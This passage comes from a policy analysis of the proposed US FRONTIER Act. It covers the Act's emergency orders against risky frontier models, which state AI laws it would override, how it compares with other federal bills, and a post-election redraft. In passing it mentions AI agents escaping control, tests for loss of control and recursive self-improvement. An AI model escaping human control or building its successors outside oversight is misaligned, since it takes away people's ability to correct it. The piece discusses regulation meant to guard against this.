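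2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and bears the burden of showing adequate evidence.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
4. While it is still in force, the Secretary may replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding and lapses after 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding on current facts.

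If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 June and the company asked for a hearing on 11 June, the decision would be due by 11 July and the order would lapse on 16 July. A final order issued that day would run until 14 October. The company could not challenge the provisional order in court until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. After that, only the federal district court in Washington could hear the case, and it could overturn the order only for legal error or arbitrary decision-making.

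Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison. By default, an order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. The order would bind the developer and those acting in concert with it, so it would do little to stop others who had already downloaded the model's weights.

The grounds for an order are broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The text on LegiScan defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, a risk that exists now qualifies even if the disaster is years away. A company's admission of a material risk in its own safety report would then be grounds for an order. A court might require more, because that reading leaves the word "imminent"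 with almost no effect.

The bill also makes this procedure the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model on these grounds. That protects companies from improvised orders, but it leaves the decision with one political appointee. A Secretary who does not want to slow the industry can decline to act, whatever a verifier reports.

### Which state laws would fall

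The override covers three subjects, as they relate to catastrophic risk: disclosure by developers, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws it targets. Applied to particular rules, the wording gives these results:

| State rule | Under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Safety plans and release reports in the three state laws | Falls |
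| Incident reports to state agencies | Falls |
| Illinois's yearly audits | Falls |
| SB 53's protection for whistleblowers | Stands, since it is not one of the three subjects |
| California's nuisance and unfair-competition suit against OpenAI | Stands, since those laws apply to everyone |
| The child-protection plan in Utah's HB 286, if Utah enacted it | Stands, under an exception for minors |
| A state ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of mass harm | Arguably stands |

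The clause doesn't mention a ban on unsafe release (the last row), like the one New York first passed in 2025, because it isn't a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting rule. Oddly, states might lose their mild publication rules but keep the power to pass much stricter laws. A developer would argue that such a ban interferes with the federal system of emergency orders, and a court might agree.

The word "new" is also ambiguous. Under the federal Act, states may not enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. If "new" means passed after the Act, the ban does not cover SB 53, but the sponsors' list of targets suggests that it does.

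The June draft's override of state law had an expiry date, but the July bill's does not. Trahan's office reported that the sponsors narrowed the override over seven weeks of feedback, according to Capitol Releases. Trahan's argument that an expiry date forces Congress to revisit the law applies equally to a narrow override, especially one covering the fastest-moving part of the field.

The override would also begin too early. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the state duties would end that day, but the federal channel for incident reports could open as late as 28 August, and the first federal safety plans would not be due until March 2028. For up to six months, there might be no US law requiring a developer to report that its agents had escaped. In a statement on Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, called the bill the strongest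 federal proposal so far but asked Congress to keep state laws until their replacements are ready.

### Government testing and voluntary access

Other federal proposals rely less on private verifiers:

| Proposal | Who examines the model | Before release? | What stops a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Not required | An order from the Commerce Secretary |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Energy Department | Yes | Failure to take part in the testing programme |
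| Gottheimer–Lawler bill, November 2026 | National Security Agency | Yes, for 30 days plus up to 30 more | Failure to carry out the agency's recommendations |
| Anthropic's draft, 2026 | Registered outside evaluators | Regular reviews | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, is the most forward-looking of the federal bills. A developer would have to give the Energy Department its code, weights or training data on request, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without taking part in the department's testing programme. The department would test for loss of control and for use by hostile states. It would also draw up options for dealing with superintelligence, up to nationalisation. Because developers would only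 have to take part, a model with alarming results could still go on sale unless Congress acted on them. The bill has no clause overriding state law.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testers lack the security clearances to replace government reviews. His bill with the Republican Mike Lawler ties a model's release to the results of those reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, but a company may release its model if the agency misses its deadline. Anthropic's draft bill would set the highest bar for stopping a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), officials would need a judge's agreement and a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The draft would override state laws on the same three subjects as the FRONTIER Act. This is consistent with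 Amodei's 2025 opposition to a freeze on state laws without a federal standard.

The Trump administration has kept its own testing voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and expressly rules out licensing. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported it as an agreement to "self-police", and no court can enforce it. Neither document overrides state law or gives the public a way to check whether companies keep their commitments.

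### One rule or many

Houchin argued for a single standard when the June draft appeared, warning against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Trahan, a Democrat, argued that a model's weights are one product for the whole country, so one standard makes sense for building them, while states should govern how AI affects people in hiring, credit and health care. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, added that conflicting rules burden small firms most.

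His association estimated the benefit to the federal budget at about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, 131 of which were enacted in 2025 alone, whereas only three states have frontier statutes, and those largely copy one another. The FRONTIER Act would mostly spare developers duplicate reports and differing deadlines.

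Fiefia defended the states with the old phrase "laboratories of democracy". He is partly right, since the federal bill takes its definitions from California and its yearly audit resembles Illinois's. But three states with nearly the same text don't test many alternatives. Congress could learn from the differences, such as New York's supervisory office and the Illinois audits, but these have yet to operate, and an override in 2027 would end some of them before they produced results.

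Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and the other leaders of a House commission on AI said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that states had acted for two decades while Congress stalled. Yet Fiefia also told the December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, leaving deepfakes, fraud and children's safety to the states. The FRONTIER Act divides responsibility in a similar way. Under that division, his own frontier bill, which he plans to bring back, would deal mostly with federal matters.

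### The election and Trahan's redraft

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, which raise electricity bills, so the poll doesn't show what voters think about preemption.

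Trahan released an outline of a revised bill on 19 November, without Obernolte's agreement. The revision would make the federal standard a minimum instead of a maximum, so it would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had asked for a similar federal law, one that matches the strongest state protections.

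A federal floor requires someone to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a state demands incident reports within 48 hours, but only when someone is hurt, while federal law allows 72 hours and covers every loss of control. The state rule has a stricter deadline but a narrower scope. A judge who compared whole laws might strike down the state rule, while one who compared clause by clause might keep the shorter deadline for incidents with injuries. A floor would also deny companies much of what they wanted from a federal law, because any state could still add duties.

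The redraft would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The July bill covers this work mainly through summaries of internal-use risk, due every three months by default, and through the verifiers of very large developers. A laboratory could train a successor between two summaries and would not owe a public report on it until release. Trahan had published no full text by the end of November, so the public did not know how much automation would trigger an audit.

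Getting the votes is the harder part. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to proceed, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans, and the bill's only Republican author had not endorsed it. If Trump, whose administration wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard, vetoed the bill, an override would need 67 senators and, with every member voting, 290 representatives. Democrats would then need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.
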